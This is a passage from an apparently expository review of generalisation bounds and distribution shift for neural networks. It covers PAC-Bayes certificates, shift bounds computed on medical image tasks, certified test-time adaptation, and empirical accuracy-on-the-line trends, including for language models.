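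The method that ignores its data is artificial, and a formula that takes a full description of the training method as input could detect it. Gastpar and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for such formulas. If a method learns one suitable part of a rich class well, no formula can estimate its risk accurately for every distribution.

In one example, an input is a list of d whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the correct label is a weighted sum of them, modulo 11. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on 91% of inputs. With fewer than d training examples, many rules fit the data, and the learning method prefers those in a particular subset. If the true rule is in the subset, the method can find it. If it isn't, some rule in the subset will often still fit the training data, and the method then returns that rule, whose risk is 91%. The training data don't distinguish the two cases.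 For this problem, no formula can estimate the risk to within 45 percentage points with a probability much above 60%, while choosing between 0 and 91% by coin toss succeeds half the time.

This doesn't prove that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a tight bound should come with a statement of the distributions for which it is tight, or with assumptions about the training method under which their second theorem doesn't apply. They acknowledge that others may doubt whether practical networks fit their definition of overparameterised, or whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere. A hospital with one patient population, for example, might well need a bound that is tight only for that population.

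### Bounds that are not vacuous

Bounds for particular networks have become informative. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, two of the proponents of surrogates, computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They trained the networks by minimising the bound itself. Each weight becomes a normal random variable, and training adjusts the distribution of the weights to keep both the training error and the divergence from the prior low.

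García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, refine this approach. They start from a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes theorem, which holds with probability at least 1−δ:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(Q)\,\|\,R_S(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(a\|b)=a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

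Here $R_S(Q)$ and $\hat R_S(Q)$ are the average risk and average training error of classifiers drawn from $Q$. Solving for the largest possible $R_S(Q)$ gives the bound. Like Bernstein's inequality, this form takes into account that low error rates fluctuate less.

On handwritten digits, one of their networks had a training error of 17.4% and a test error of 16.3%. The bound on its error, at 97.5% confidence, was 33.5%, about twice the test error. Further tuning reduced the best bound to 31.5%. These figures are for a classifier that draws new random weights for each prediction. Setting every weight to its mean instead lowers the test error to 9.6%, but the bound doesn't apply to that classifier.

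CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, is harder. The best bound on the error was 73.8%, for a network with only 9,946 parameters, while guessing gives an error of 90%. A network with 315,722 parameters had a bound of 75.8%, and networks with nine or more layers had vacuous bounds. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute the loose bounds to the divergence term, which grows with the number of weights even if only a few combinations of them matter. They think the PAC-Bayes framework in its current state is very unlikely to explain why deep learning works.

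A better prior reduces the divergence. Others have obtained much tighter bounds for larger networks on CIFAR-10 by training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. García-Pérez and colleagues avoid this method because, in earlier work on CIFAR-10, the posterior hardly differed from such a prior and was no more accurate. The rest of the data therefore served mainly as a test set.

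For large models, it also helps to leave most of the parameters alone. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, build a model for a new task as a weighted average of existing models:

$$\theta=\alpha_1\theta_1+\dots+\alpha_k\theta_k.$$

Only the weights α depend on the new data, so the divergence doesn't grow with the size of the models. Kim and colleagues used 100 labelled examples per task. They merged image models with about 88 million parameters each and, separately, versions of Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion.

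| Merged model | Task | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, one weight per source model | Handwritten digits | 13.5% | 36.0% |
| Image model, one weight per layer, prior trained on half the examples | Handwritten digits | 11.7% | 30.9% |
| Language model | Order of adjectives | 23.9% | 35.7% |
| Language model | Recognising sarcasm | 39.2% | 60.3% |
| Language model | Whether a set of directions leads back to the start | 49.2% | 58.4% |

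Kim and colleagues call a bound vacuous only if it reaches 100%. The last task has yes-or-no answers, so a bound of 58.4% is worse than the 50% error expected from guessing, and the model barely does better than guessing. The main results cover only tasks on which merging worked, and an appendix covers the rest. The number of merging weights also affects the bound, which was 257% for digits with one weight per layer and an ordinary prior. With a few thousand examples instead of 100, the bounds for their image models came within about five percentage points of the training error.

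Kim and colleagues also describe a 2024 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models with about 100 million parameters from tens of thousands of data points. Lotfi's group restricted the weights to a finite set of values and used a bound for finite classes. The same argument required 28 billion examples for a 100-megabyte network, but it works much better when the trained model has a short description.

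### Comparison with a held-out test set

A hospital that only wants to know its classifier's risk can usually get a tighter estimate by holding some patients out of training than by using a learning bound. With the ten measurements and 10,000 patients, about 40 held-out patients give the same 20-point margin as the VC bound on all 10,000. Bottou's general rule is that holding out a fraction of the data inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of error patterns is enough to match the best learning bounds. The hospital therefore needs fewer test examples to match the bound when the class is richer.

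The PAC-Bayes bounds are closer, but García-Pérez and colleagues say they remain significantly weaker than estimates from a test set. For their digit network, applying Hoeffding's inequality to 10,000 fresh images would give a bound of about 18% on the risk, compared with the PAC-Bayes bound of 33.5% at the same confidence. A test set can also be used to bound the risk of the version with fixed weights, at about 11%.

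Very small samples may be an exception, because holding out examples makes the trained model worse. Kim and colleagues compared two ways of using a small set of labelled images. One trains a model on half of them and computes a bound by testing it on the other half. The other trains a prior on the first half, then uses the second half both to improve the model and to compute a PAC-Bayes bound. The PAC-Bayes bound was usually lower than the test-set bound.

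This result is surprising given the formulas for the two bounds. If a classifier errs on 4 of 50 held-out images, a test-set bound at 95% confidence is about 21%. The PAC-Bayes bound with the same error rate is about 30% even if the posterior equals the prior, because it contains log(n/δ) where the test-set bound has log(1/δ). To match the test-set bound, the second half of the data would have to reduce the error on those images from 8% to about 3% without moving the posterior away from the prior. The PAC-Bayes bound's advantage may therefore not hold for other methods or datasets.

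Bottou accepts that computing a mediocre bound on the test error makes little sense when measuring the error directly takes a fraction of the time. The argument for still working on bounds is that an accurate one must account for whatever makes a method generalise, such as the overlap between the errors of retrained networks. Gastpar and colleagues likewise think a test set gives little insight into why a method works. A good theory could predict how the error of a hospital's model would change with a wider network or twice as many patients, before anyone trained the new model.

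## Bounds computed on neural networks under shift

A held-out test set from the hospital that supplied the training data measures only source risk. A bound on the risk at another hospital, whose X-rays have no diagnoses yet, has to rely on labelled source data, unlabelled target data and some assumption that connects them. Many papers prove such bounds, but very few compute them. Breitholtz and Johansson computed them for neural networks, and later researchers have tried to replace the terms that made the values large or impossible to obtain.

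### Four bounds that survive the screening

Breitholtz and Johansson rejected 22 of the 25 bounds they surveyed because each contains an intractable divergence or a term like the joint error λ. Under overlap, a hospital could estimate the joint error of a given network by importance weighting. But it would first have to find a network with low joint error, which is a new learning problem.

Two of the remaining three bounds measure sampling error with quantities that are also intractable for neural networks, so Breitholtz and Johansson replaced those quantities with PAC-Bayes terms. For comparison, they added a fourth bound that requires target labels.

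| Bound | How the shift enters | What it requires besides the two samples |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Weights each source error by w and multiplies the PAC-Bayes term by β | The density ratio |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies the source's joint errors and part of the PAC-Bayes term by β | β |
| Mean discrepancy | Adds a distance between the two input distributions | An expected loss that varies smoothly with the input |
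| Additive | Adds the changes in disagreement and in joint errors | Target labels |

Pascal Germain and colleagues proved the multiplicative and additive bounds. Both use the fact that, for two networks drawn at random from the posterior Q, the average risk of Q is half the probability that they disagree plus the probability that both are wrong. Disagreement on target patients can be measured without labels, so only the joint errors have to be bounded using source data. The multiplicative bound allows for joint errors being up to β times as frequent in the target as in the source. The distance in the third bound is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between the two hospitals' averages of any function in a chosen class of smooth functions.

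### Two mixtures with a known density ratio

Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap hold by design. In the first, a network has to tell handwritten digits below five from the others. The images come from MNIST and MNIST-M, a version with photographic backgrounds. In the source, 1/12 of the zeros, 2/12 of the ones, and so on up to 10/12 of the nines come from MNIST-M. The target contains the remaining images. A zero with a photographic background is therefore 11 times as common in the target as in the source, so β is about 11.

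The second task uses chest X-rays from two public collections, CheXpert and the NIH's ChestX-ray14. The source consists of CheXpert and 20% of the NIH images, 246,072 images in all. The target is the other 89,696 NIH images, and β is again about 11. The network has to recognise X-rays with no finding. In most experiments, the images are first shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

Three networks were trained on each task, without target data: a small convolutional network (LeNet-5), a fully connected network with about a million weights, and the much larger ResNet50.

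### Setting the prior with part of the data

For a distribution Q over networks, the importance-weighting bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R_T(h)]\le\frac1\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R_w(h)]+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)m},$$

where $\hat R_w$ is the weighted error on m source examples, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. P and Q are normal distributions with the same variance around two sets of weights. The divergence between them is the squared distance between the two sets, divided by twice that variance.

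If each of a million weights moves by 0.01 during training and the standard deviation is 0.03, the divergence is about 56,000. With m = 50,000, the last term is then at least 2.2 even when β is 1, so the bound is vacuous even without any shift. All four bounds were vacuous when the prior did not depend on the data.

To bring the prior closer to the posterior, Breitholtz and Johansson used a method that Dziugaite and colleagues had developed for data without shift. They trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the data) on a random part of the source sample, often 30%, and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then trained the network for five more epochs on the whole source sample, centred the posterior on the new weights, and computed the bound on the examples not used for the prior.

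If each weight now moves by only 0.001, the divergence falls to about 560. At γ = 1/2 and 95% confidence, the last term is 2.2 percentage points without shift, and the factor β raises it about 11-fold, to 25 points. Sampling and shift therefore amplify each other in the bound, even though the divergence measures how far training moved the network, which has nothing to do with the target hospital.

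### Which bounds became informative

With these priors, some of the bounds became informative. The additive bound was the tightest overall, but it uses target labels, and the part that depends on them can dominate its value. The importance-weighting bound was nearly as tight, and it was the tightest that a hospital could estimate without those labels.

The multiplicative bound was generally larger because it multiplies every joint error by 11, including errors on inputs that are rare in the target. If two networks from the posterior are both wrong on 2% of source patients, this term alone is at least 22%. Importance weighting would multiply an error by 11 only for patients in the group with that weight. In the mean-discrepancy bound, the distance between the two sets of images was large, and training couldn't reduce it because it doesn't depend on the network.

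The bounds were poor guides to when to stop training. As training continues, the divergence between the posterior and the prior grows, even while the target error is still falling, so the bound and the target error reach their minimums at different points. The bounds tended to be lower for architectures that performed better, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider this evidence inconclusive.

García-Pérez and colleagues object that such priors leave the remaining data to serve mainly as a test set, and this seems to apply here too. Breitholtz and Johansson attribute the tightness of importance weighting to a point in training where the divergence is very small. At that point, the bound is close to a weighted test of a network that has hardly moved from the prior.

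### How the design helped

The X-ray task resembles transfer between hospitals but is easier. The target contains no CheXpert images, so they all get weight 0. The weighted source error is therefore the error on about 22,400 labelled NIH images, drawn from the same collection as the target. A hospital with that many labelled target X-rays could hold out 15,700 of them and test its finished network directly, with a margin of about one percentage point at 95% confidence.

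Breitholtz and Johansson also took the density ratio as known. This ratio can be very large between real hospitals. Zech and colleagues' network, for example, recognised the hospital so reliably that the implied ratio was about 2,000. With β at 2,000 and m at 50,000, the last term of the bound is 24 points even if the posterior and prior are identical. Standard benchmarks have the same problem. In one, networks are trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, and the two kinds of image hardly overlap in pixels. Overlap is safest to assume when the target is a subgroup of the source, such as the women among a hospital's patients.

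The computed values are also estimates of the bounds, since each one averages over only five pairs of networks drawn from the posterior. Hoeffding's inequality for ten draws would add 39 points at 95% confidence. The true sampling error is probably far smaller, because networks drawn from a narrow posterior make nearly the same mistakes, but a strict guarantee would have to allow for it.

### Searching for the worst critic

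Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg proposed a way around both D and β in 2023. D covers every pair of classifiers, but the hospital has already trained its classifier h, so only the other member of the pair is unknown. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, describe this approach and extend it. The disagreement discrepancy between h and another classifier h′ is

$$\Delta(h,h')=R_T(h,h')-R_S(h,h').$$

If one rule y\* gives the correct label at both hospitals, then $R_T(h)=R_S(h)+\Delta(h,y^*)$ exactly. Nobody knows y\*, so the method trains a critic to agree with h on source inputs and contradict it on target inputs. It then assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of y\*. With $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples, the bound is

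$$R_T(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,\text{critic})+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}.$$

With 10,000 examples from each hospital and 99% confidence, the last term is 3.4 points, whatever the size of the network.

The tightness of the bound depends on which critics are allowed. A critic that could tell which hospital an image came from would agree with h on every source image and disagree on every target image, making the bound about 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore restricted the critic to linear functions of the network's last-layer features or of its output scores. This restriction makes the bound informative, but the assumption becomes less likely to hold.

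The assumption can fail in the earlier example, where the source patients are healthy and have odd numbers, and the target patients are ill and have even numbers. If the critic must be a threshold, its disagreement with a classifier that calls everyone healthy can rise by at most 1% between the two hospitals. With enough data, the bound on the error is then close to 1%, although the actual error is 100%.

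Mishra and Liu found a different problem when source and target overlap. The critic then has to agree and disagree with h on the same kinds of input, and training tends to make it more pessimistic than necessary. Their overlap-aware version, ODD, trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and weights each target input's contribution to the disagreement by the estimated probability that the input comes from the target.

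This also assumes that misdiagnosed patients in the region of overlap make up no larger a share of the target than of the source. This assumption can fail under ordinary covariate shift. Suppose a classifier errs on 30% of patients over eighty and 10% of everyone else, and patients over eighty make up 5% of the source and 20% of the target. Everyone is in the region of overlap, but the error is 11% on the source and 14% on the target.

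Mishra and Liu compared the two methods on ten image datasets and one dataset of online comments. The table gives the average distance between predicted and true accuracy, and the share of predictions that were valid, meaning no higher than the true accuracy. Adversarial training trains a network to produce similar features for source and target data. Average thresholded confidence is an earlier method that predicts accuracy from the network's confidence, without a guarantee.

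| Method | Ordinary training: distance | Valid | Adversarial training: distance | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement discrepancy, features | 28.4 points | 100% | 18.9 points | 100% |
| Disagreement discrepancy, output scores | 15.3 points | 98.9% | 8.8 points | 75.0% |
| ODD, features | 25.4 points | 98.9% | 16.6 points | 93.3% |
| ODD, output scores | 11.9 points | 93.4% | 7.4 points | 73.3% |
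| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 points | 28.6% | 8.3 points | 20.0% |

The confidence level was 99%, so about 1% of the bounds should have failed. With output scores and ordinary training, the original method failed at about that rate and ODD failed in 6.6% of cases. After adversarial training, both failed in at least a quarter of cases. Adversarial training can remove the information a critic would need to disagree with the network. For example, data from two hospitals can look alike in the features even when the network does badly at one of them. The last term of the bound already allows for sampling error, which therefore can't explain failures this frequent, so the assumptions must have been false in many of these cases.

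### Pairing source patients with target patients

Bounds based on optimal transport drop the requirement of overlap. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, pair source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, apart from a small penalty that makes the best pairing unique. Two patients in a pair can have different losses because their inputs differ or because their labels do. If the model's output changes by at most $L_h$ per unit of distance between inputs, and the loss by at most $L'$ per unit of output and $L$ per unit of label, then

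$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+L_hL'\,S_X+L\,S_{Y|X}.$$

$S_X$ is the average distance between paired inputs, including the penalty, and $S_{Y|X}$ is the average distance between the label distributions of paired patients. For example, if the source risk is 0.12, $S_X$ is 2, $S_{Y|X}$ is 0.05, $L_h$ is 0.1 and the other constants are 1, the bound is 0.37.

The bound contains no supremum over a class, no β and no λ, and it allows the relation between input and label to change. But it requires the model to respond smoothly to its input. A yes-or-no diagnosis jumps at the threshold, so the bound applies instead to losses such as the absolute error of a predicted probability.

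Estimating $S_{Y|X}$ also requires labels from the target hospital. With those labels the hospital could measure its target risk directly, so the bound is more useful for finding out why a model fails than for guaranteeing that it won't. The estimate also compares single labels instead of distributions, so label noise inflates it. Suppose every patient at both hospitals has a 10% chance of disease regardless of the X-ray. The true $S_{Y|X}$ is 0, but paired patients have different labels 18% of the time, so the estimate approaches 0.18.

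Distances are hard to estimate too. In k dimensions, the usual estimate of $S_X$ is too high by an amount that shrinks only like $n^{-1/k}$, so when k = 20, halving the excess takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each hospital's sample in two and using the distance between the halves to estimate the excess. They prove that the corrected estimate is accurate above some sample size, but don't give that size. For a given n, the result is therefore an estimate of a bound, and the estimate could be too low.

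For a small network trained to predict the stability of enzymes in one family, the bound closely followed the test error on 179 other families. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, repeated the experiment with 60 families as the source and 120 as targets, and attributed most of the failure to changes in the relation between input and label. They also applied the bound to the last layer of image classifiers, where it tracked the error well on coloured digits. It was much looser on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and drawings, though it still rose and fell with the error within each training run.

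Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, take a related approach to recurrent networks, which process sequences. They treat the shift as a disturbance added to the inputs and calculate how much the network can amplify it in the worst case, without comparing distributions. They replace the trained network's dynamics with a linear approximation, so the result depends on how good that approximation is.

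### When only summary statistics are available

A hospital that wants to know how well its model would perform nationwide may not have even unlabelled data from the national population. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, assume that the hospital knows the joint distribution of a few variables that affect who attends, such as age and income, and only the means and variances of the rest. They weight patients by the first group of variables in the usual way and assume the worst case for the rest.

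Suppose disability also affects attendance, and 10% of the hospital's patients are disabled. If a combination of measurements and diagnosis occurs in 6% of disabled patients and 1% of the others, it occurs in 1.5% of patients overall. The bound multiplies the loss for that combination by 6/1.5 = 4, as if everyone in the country were disabled. For a combination that is more common among the other patients, it weights the loss as if no one were disabled. The bound is loose partly because these two assumptions can't both be true.

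In simulations with records from All of Us, a large US health study, the bound was valid in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for the best alternative. On average it exceeded the true log loss by 0.06. It assumes that the variables that affect selection are known or correctly guessed, and that every kind of patient in the country also appears at the hospital. When the sample is small or selection is strong, these assumptions can fail and the bound can be too low. The models were boosted decision trees and logistic regressions on mostly binary data, so the result doesn't extend directly to neural networks that analyse X-rays.

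### Certifying an update

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network after deployment, using the unlabelled inputs it receives, and can make the network worse. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) bounds the updated model's target risk minus the original's. The updated model replaces the original only if the upper bound on this difference is below zero by a chosen margin.

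Comparing the two models directly removes some of the looseness, because errors they share cancel. Tracking the direction of the shift is a second improvement. Suppose 20% of source patients and 80% of target patients have a shadow on the lung, and the presence or absence of a shadow indicates the correct diagnosis 98% of the time. The original model calls everyone healthy and the update calls everyone ill. The update is then 57.6 percentage points less accurate than the original on source patients and 57.6 points more accurate on target patients.

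A certificate that uses only the size of the shift can never accept this update, because a shift of the same size in the opposite direction would increase the error. Its upper bound on the change in error is +182 points. The directional certificate uses the fact that shadows became more common and that the update does better on patients with a shadow, which gives a bound of −49 points. With 10,000 labelled source patients and 10,000 unlabelled patients from each hospital, the directional certificate accepted the update in all 1,000 repetitions. With samples of 500, it accepted the update only 3% of the time.

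The calculation assumes that a shadow indicates the same thing at both hospitals, which only labels from the target hospital could confirm. The tightest certificates also require inputs to fall into a few known types.

The certificate abstained on less artificial data. Ariq and colleagues grouped forest cover records into 8 or 32 types and tried to transfer models between regions. Adapting without a check raised the error by up to 2.75 points in the main experiments. The certificate blocked every harmful update, but it also rejected every useful one, so never adapting would have done equally well.

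For neural networks, the paper tests the certificate on image classifiers updated with TENT, which adjusts a network so that its predictions on new images become more confident. The paper groups the networks' features into 32 types. This setup breaks the theorem's assumptions because the updated networks can treat images of the same type differently and the image corruptions change what a type implies about the label. The paper therefore presents the results only as a diagnostic.

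| Rule | Average error, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Average error, corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Never adapt | 30.8% | 85.7% |
| Always adapt | 13.4% | 67.0% |
| Follow the certificate | 30.8% | 85.7% |
| Test the update on labelled target images | 13.8% | 67.0% |

The certificate rejected all 36 updates. Under the strongest noise on CIFAR-10, TENT cut the error from 74.2% to 27.7%, but the upper bound on the change in error was +88.6 points. The labelled test accepted most of the useful updates and none of the harmful ones.

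## Observed accuracy on shifted data and tests on small target samples

Most bounds computed under shift are far above the true error or rest on assumptions that a user, such as a hospital, can't check. Many groups have tested models on labelled shifted data, and their results are often regular enough to predict a new model's accuracy, although no theorem guarantees that the pattern will continue.

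### Rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, studied a shift about as mild as one could arrange. They repeated, as closely as they could, the procedure that produced the test images of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 kinds of object. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the same database as the originals, and two graduate students labelled them under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels. They then used both the old and new images to test models from about a decade of research.

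| Model | Accuracy on original test set | Accuracy on new test set |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Random features on CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Best model on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed. In percentage points, straight lines fitted the results well:

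$$\text{new}=1.69\times\text{original}-72.7\ \text{(CIFAR-10)},\qquad \text{new}=1.11\times\text{original}-20.2\ \text{(ImageNet)}.$$

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. Sampling error could account for only about one point of the drop. Years of tuning models on the old test sets was a more plausible cause, but the evidence counts against it. By the union bound, choosing among a million fixed models on 10,000 images should inflate accuracy by at most about 3 points, whereas common networks lost about 8 on CIFAR-10. This argument isn't conclusive, because the models weren't fixed: researchers designed new ones in light of earlier scores. But if tuning had caused the drop, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, and they tended to lose less.

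*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained most of the drop on ImageNet. The new test set was meant to match the old one in how often workers agreed that an image showed the labelled object. But measured agreement is noisy, so images that seem to match can differ in their true agreement. After remeasuring agreement and correcting for this bias, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues could not account for about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points. Even a careful attempt to reproduce a distribution can therefore produce an unintended shift.

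### Straight lines on other shifts

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looks for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. It plots each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy, both after a probit transformation, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that a straight line explains.

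| Source and target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and another rebuilt version of it | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet and the rebuilt version | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images and those from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs and those from new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models without pretraining | 63 | 0.536 |

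On CIFAR-10, increasing the training set from 1% to 80% of the data improved accuracy on both the source and shifted distributions but did not change the linear relation between the two accuracies.

In these experiments, source accuracy predicted target accuracy even though the two differed a lot. Bounds based on the divergence D don't predict this. They limit the difference between the two accuracies, so they give a precise prediction of target accuracy only when that difference is small.

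Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which such a line appears. Labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input with label y is normal with mean yμ and variance σ² in each of k dimensions. A linear classifier with weights θ of length 1 then has source accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the target, the mean becomes aμ + bΔ, with Δ a random direction of length 1, and the noise is c times as large. Therefore

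$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T)=\frac ac\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S)+\frac{b\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{c\,\sigma}.$$

If the classifier doesn't depend on Δ, the product θ·Δ is only of order $1/\sqrt k$, so the last term nearly vanishes in high dimensions. With a = 0.7 and c = 1, a source accuracy of 95% then corresponds to a target accuracy of 87.5%, and 80% corresponds to 72.2%. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a linear relationship between source and target squared error for random-feature networks of different widths.

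### Broken and reversed trends

Camelyon17, the dataset whose shift is most like our hospital example, showed no such line. It contains images of breast-cancer tissue from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their samples differently. A classifier has to decide whether a patch of tissue contains tumour. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the source hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it.

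How well a line fits source and target accuracy can also depend on details of the shift that look unimportant. When Miller and colleagues added noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was 0.44 if the noise was independent across pixels and 0.93 if it had the same correlations between pixels as the images. Their Gaussian model predicts this difference, because the linear relationship holds in that model if the target covariance is a multiple of the source covariance.

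The slope of target accuracy against source accuracy is sometimes negative. Suppose a shadow indicates the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients at both the source and target hospitals, while a metal marker does so for 95% at the source and 50% at the target. A model that follows the marker for a random fraction q of patients, and the shadow for the rest, has source accuracy 90 + 5q and target accuracy 90 − 40q, in percent. Target accuracy therefore falls by eight points for each point gained at the source. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such inverse relations in several real datasets. They point out that researchers who select models by source accuracy will then miss the best ones for the target.

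Noisy labels are one possible cause. A model that fits wrong labels has to use features that have nothing to do with the disease. These features may reduce accuracy only slightly on source data but a lot on target data where they are distributed differently. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on target error for linear classifiers under such conditions and show that source and target accuracy can become negatively correlated.

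### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Fitting a line to accuracy requires target labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) estimated the line without labels by measuring how often two networks give the same answer and plotting this agreement on the target against agreement on the source. When accuracies lay on a line, agreements did too, usually with nearly the same slope and intercept. A hospital could therefore train several networks, fit a line to their agreements and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy.

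For one rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, the line fitted to agreement has slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205 on the probit scale. For a network with 95% source accuracy, this line gives a target accuracy of 88.6%, while the line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%. For another rebuilt version, the two slopes differed by more than chance would explain, and the agreement line gives 87.6% for the same source accuracy, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%. Across the datasets where the pattern held, Baek and colleagues report average errors of at most 2 points for their full method.

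A poor linear fit for agreement can also serve as a warning, as on Camelyon17, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. But a good fit doesn't prove that the estimate is right. If all the networks learn the same misleading marker, they will still agree at a hospital where they are all wrong. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that with misleading features of this kind, accuracy follows a curve and agreement lies above it. Unlike the bounds that use a worst-case critic, the agreement method has no confidence level. Mishra and Liu also note that label-free estimates often overstate performance when the shift is large.

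Another reason networks that share a pretrained model can agree too much is that brief fine-tuning may leave their errors nearly the same. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares ways of making such networks differ. Starting each from a different random output layer worked reliably, but shuffling the training data or using different subsets of it did not. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average relative error of the estimate was 15% with random output layers and 36–37% with the other two methods.

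*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranks models that classify white blood cells from images. With equal numbers of each cell type, agreement had a correlation of 0.88 with performance on the new images, compared with only 0.27 for source accuracy. Another label-free measure, based on how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the cell types, reached 0.89, but it failed when some cell types became much more common than others, as they are in clinics. The paper did not test agreement under those conditions.

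### Language models in 2025 and 2026

For language models, the clearest regularity concerns loss. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analysed over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The losses $L_x$ and $L_y$ on two datasets followed

$$L_y\approx K\,(L_x-E_x)^{\kappa}+E_y,$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are estimates of the lowest losses that models trained on the same text can reach, and K and κ come from the fit. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, while changing the model's size or architecture hardly did. However, a predictable loss doesn't imply useful accuracy. On one set of science questions, a model's loss followed the curve although its accuracy never rose above guessing.

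*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that loss on familiar text predicts loss on unfamiliar text better than the network's geometric properties do.

Success on one shifted test is weaker evidence of success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At each checkpoint, they predicted accuracy on seven shifted tests from accuracy on the source, then checked whether a model that beat the prediction on one test also beat it on others. The correlation was positive for some models and negative for others, with no clear pattern. This doesn't contradict the linear trends between source and shifted accuracy, because they had removed the part of each score that source accuracy predicts. The raw scores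 also varied widely between tests. One model scored 96.1% on its source test, 86.0% on one shifted test and 49.7% on another, where guessing scores 50%.

Rankings of language models also vary between tests meant to measure similar abilities. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of about 0.62 to 0.71 between a mathematics competition and other mathematics tests. Ignoring ties, two randomly chosen models would come in the same order on both tests 81% to 86% of the time. For agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 across six benchmarks. It also describes a contest in which planning scores were 11.3 points lower on private tasks than on public ones, although the rankings were still correlated.

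Even rewording the questions can change a model's answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that, among larger models, the more accurate ones answered paraphrased questions more consistently, but among smaller models the more accurate ones were less consistent.

Methods that predict when a model is wrong have the same problem. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tests predictors that use a language model's internal states to judge whether its code is correct. When the language changed, these predictors lost most of their advantage over the model's own confidence. The remaining advantage was about 0.05 for one model and none for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

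### Prediction by analogy

If a hospital has already tested several models on target patients, a line fitted to their results can reasonably predict the accuracy of a similar model. A hospital without target labels has to use a line from other shifts or rely on agreement between models. Either way, it assumes that its own shift resembles those where the method worked. The published shifts are not a random sample of the shifts that hospitals encounter, so the method's success rate on them isn't the probability that it will work for the next hospital. The line failed to predict target accuracy on Camelyon17, the closest precedent here.

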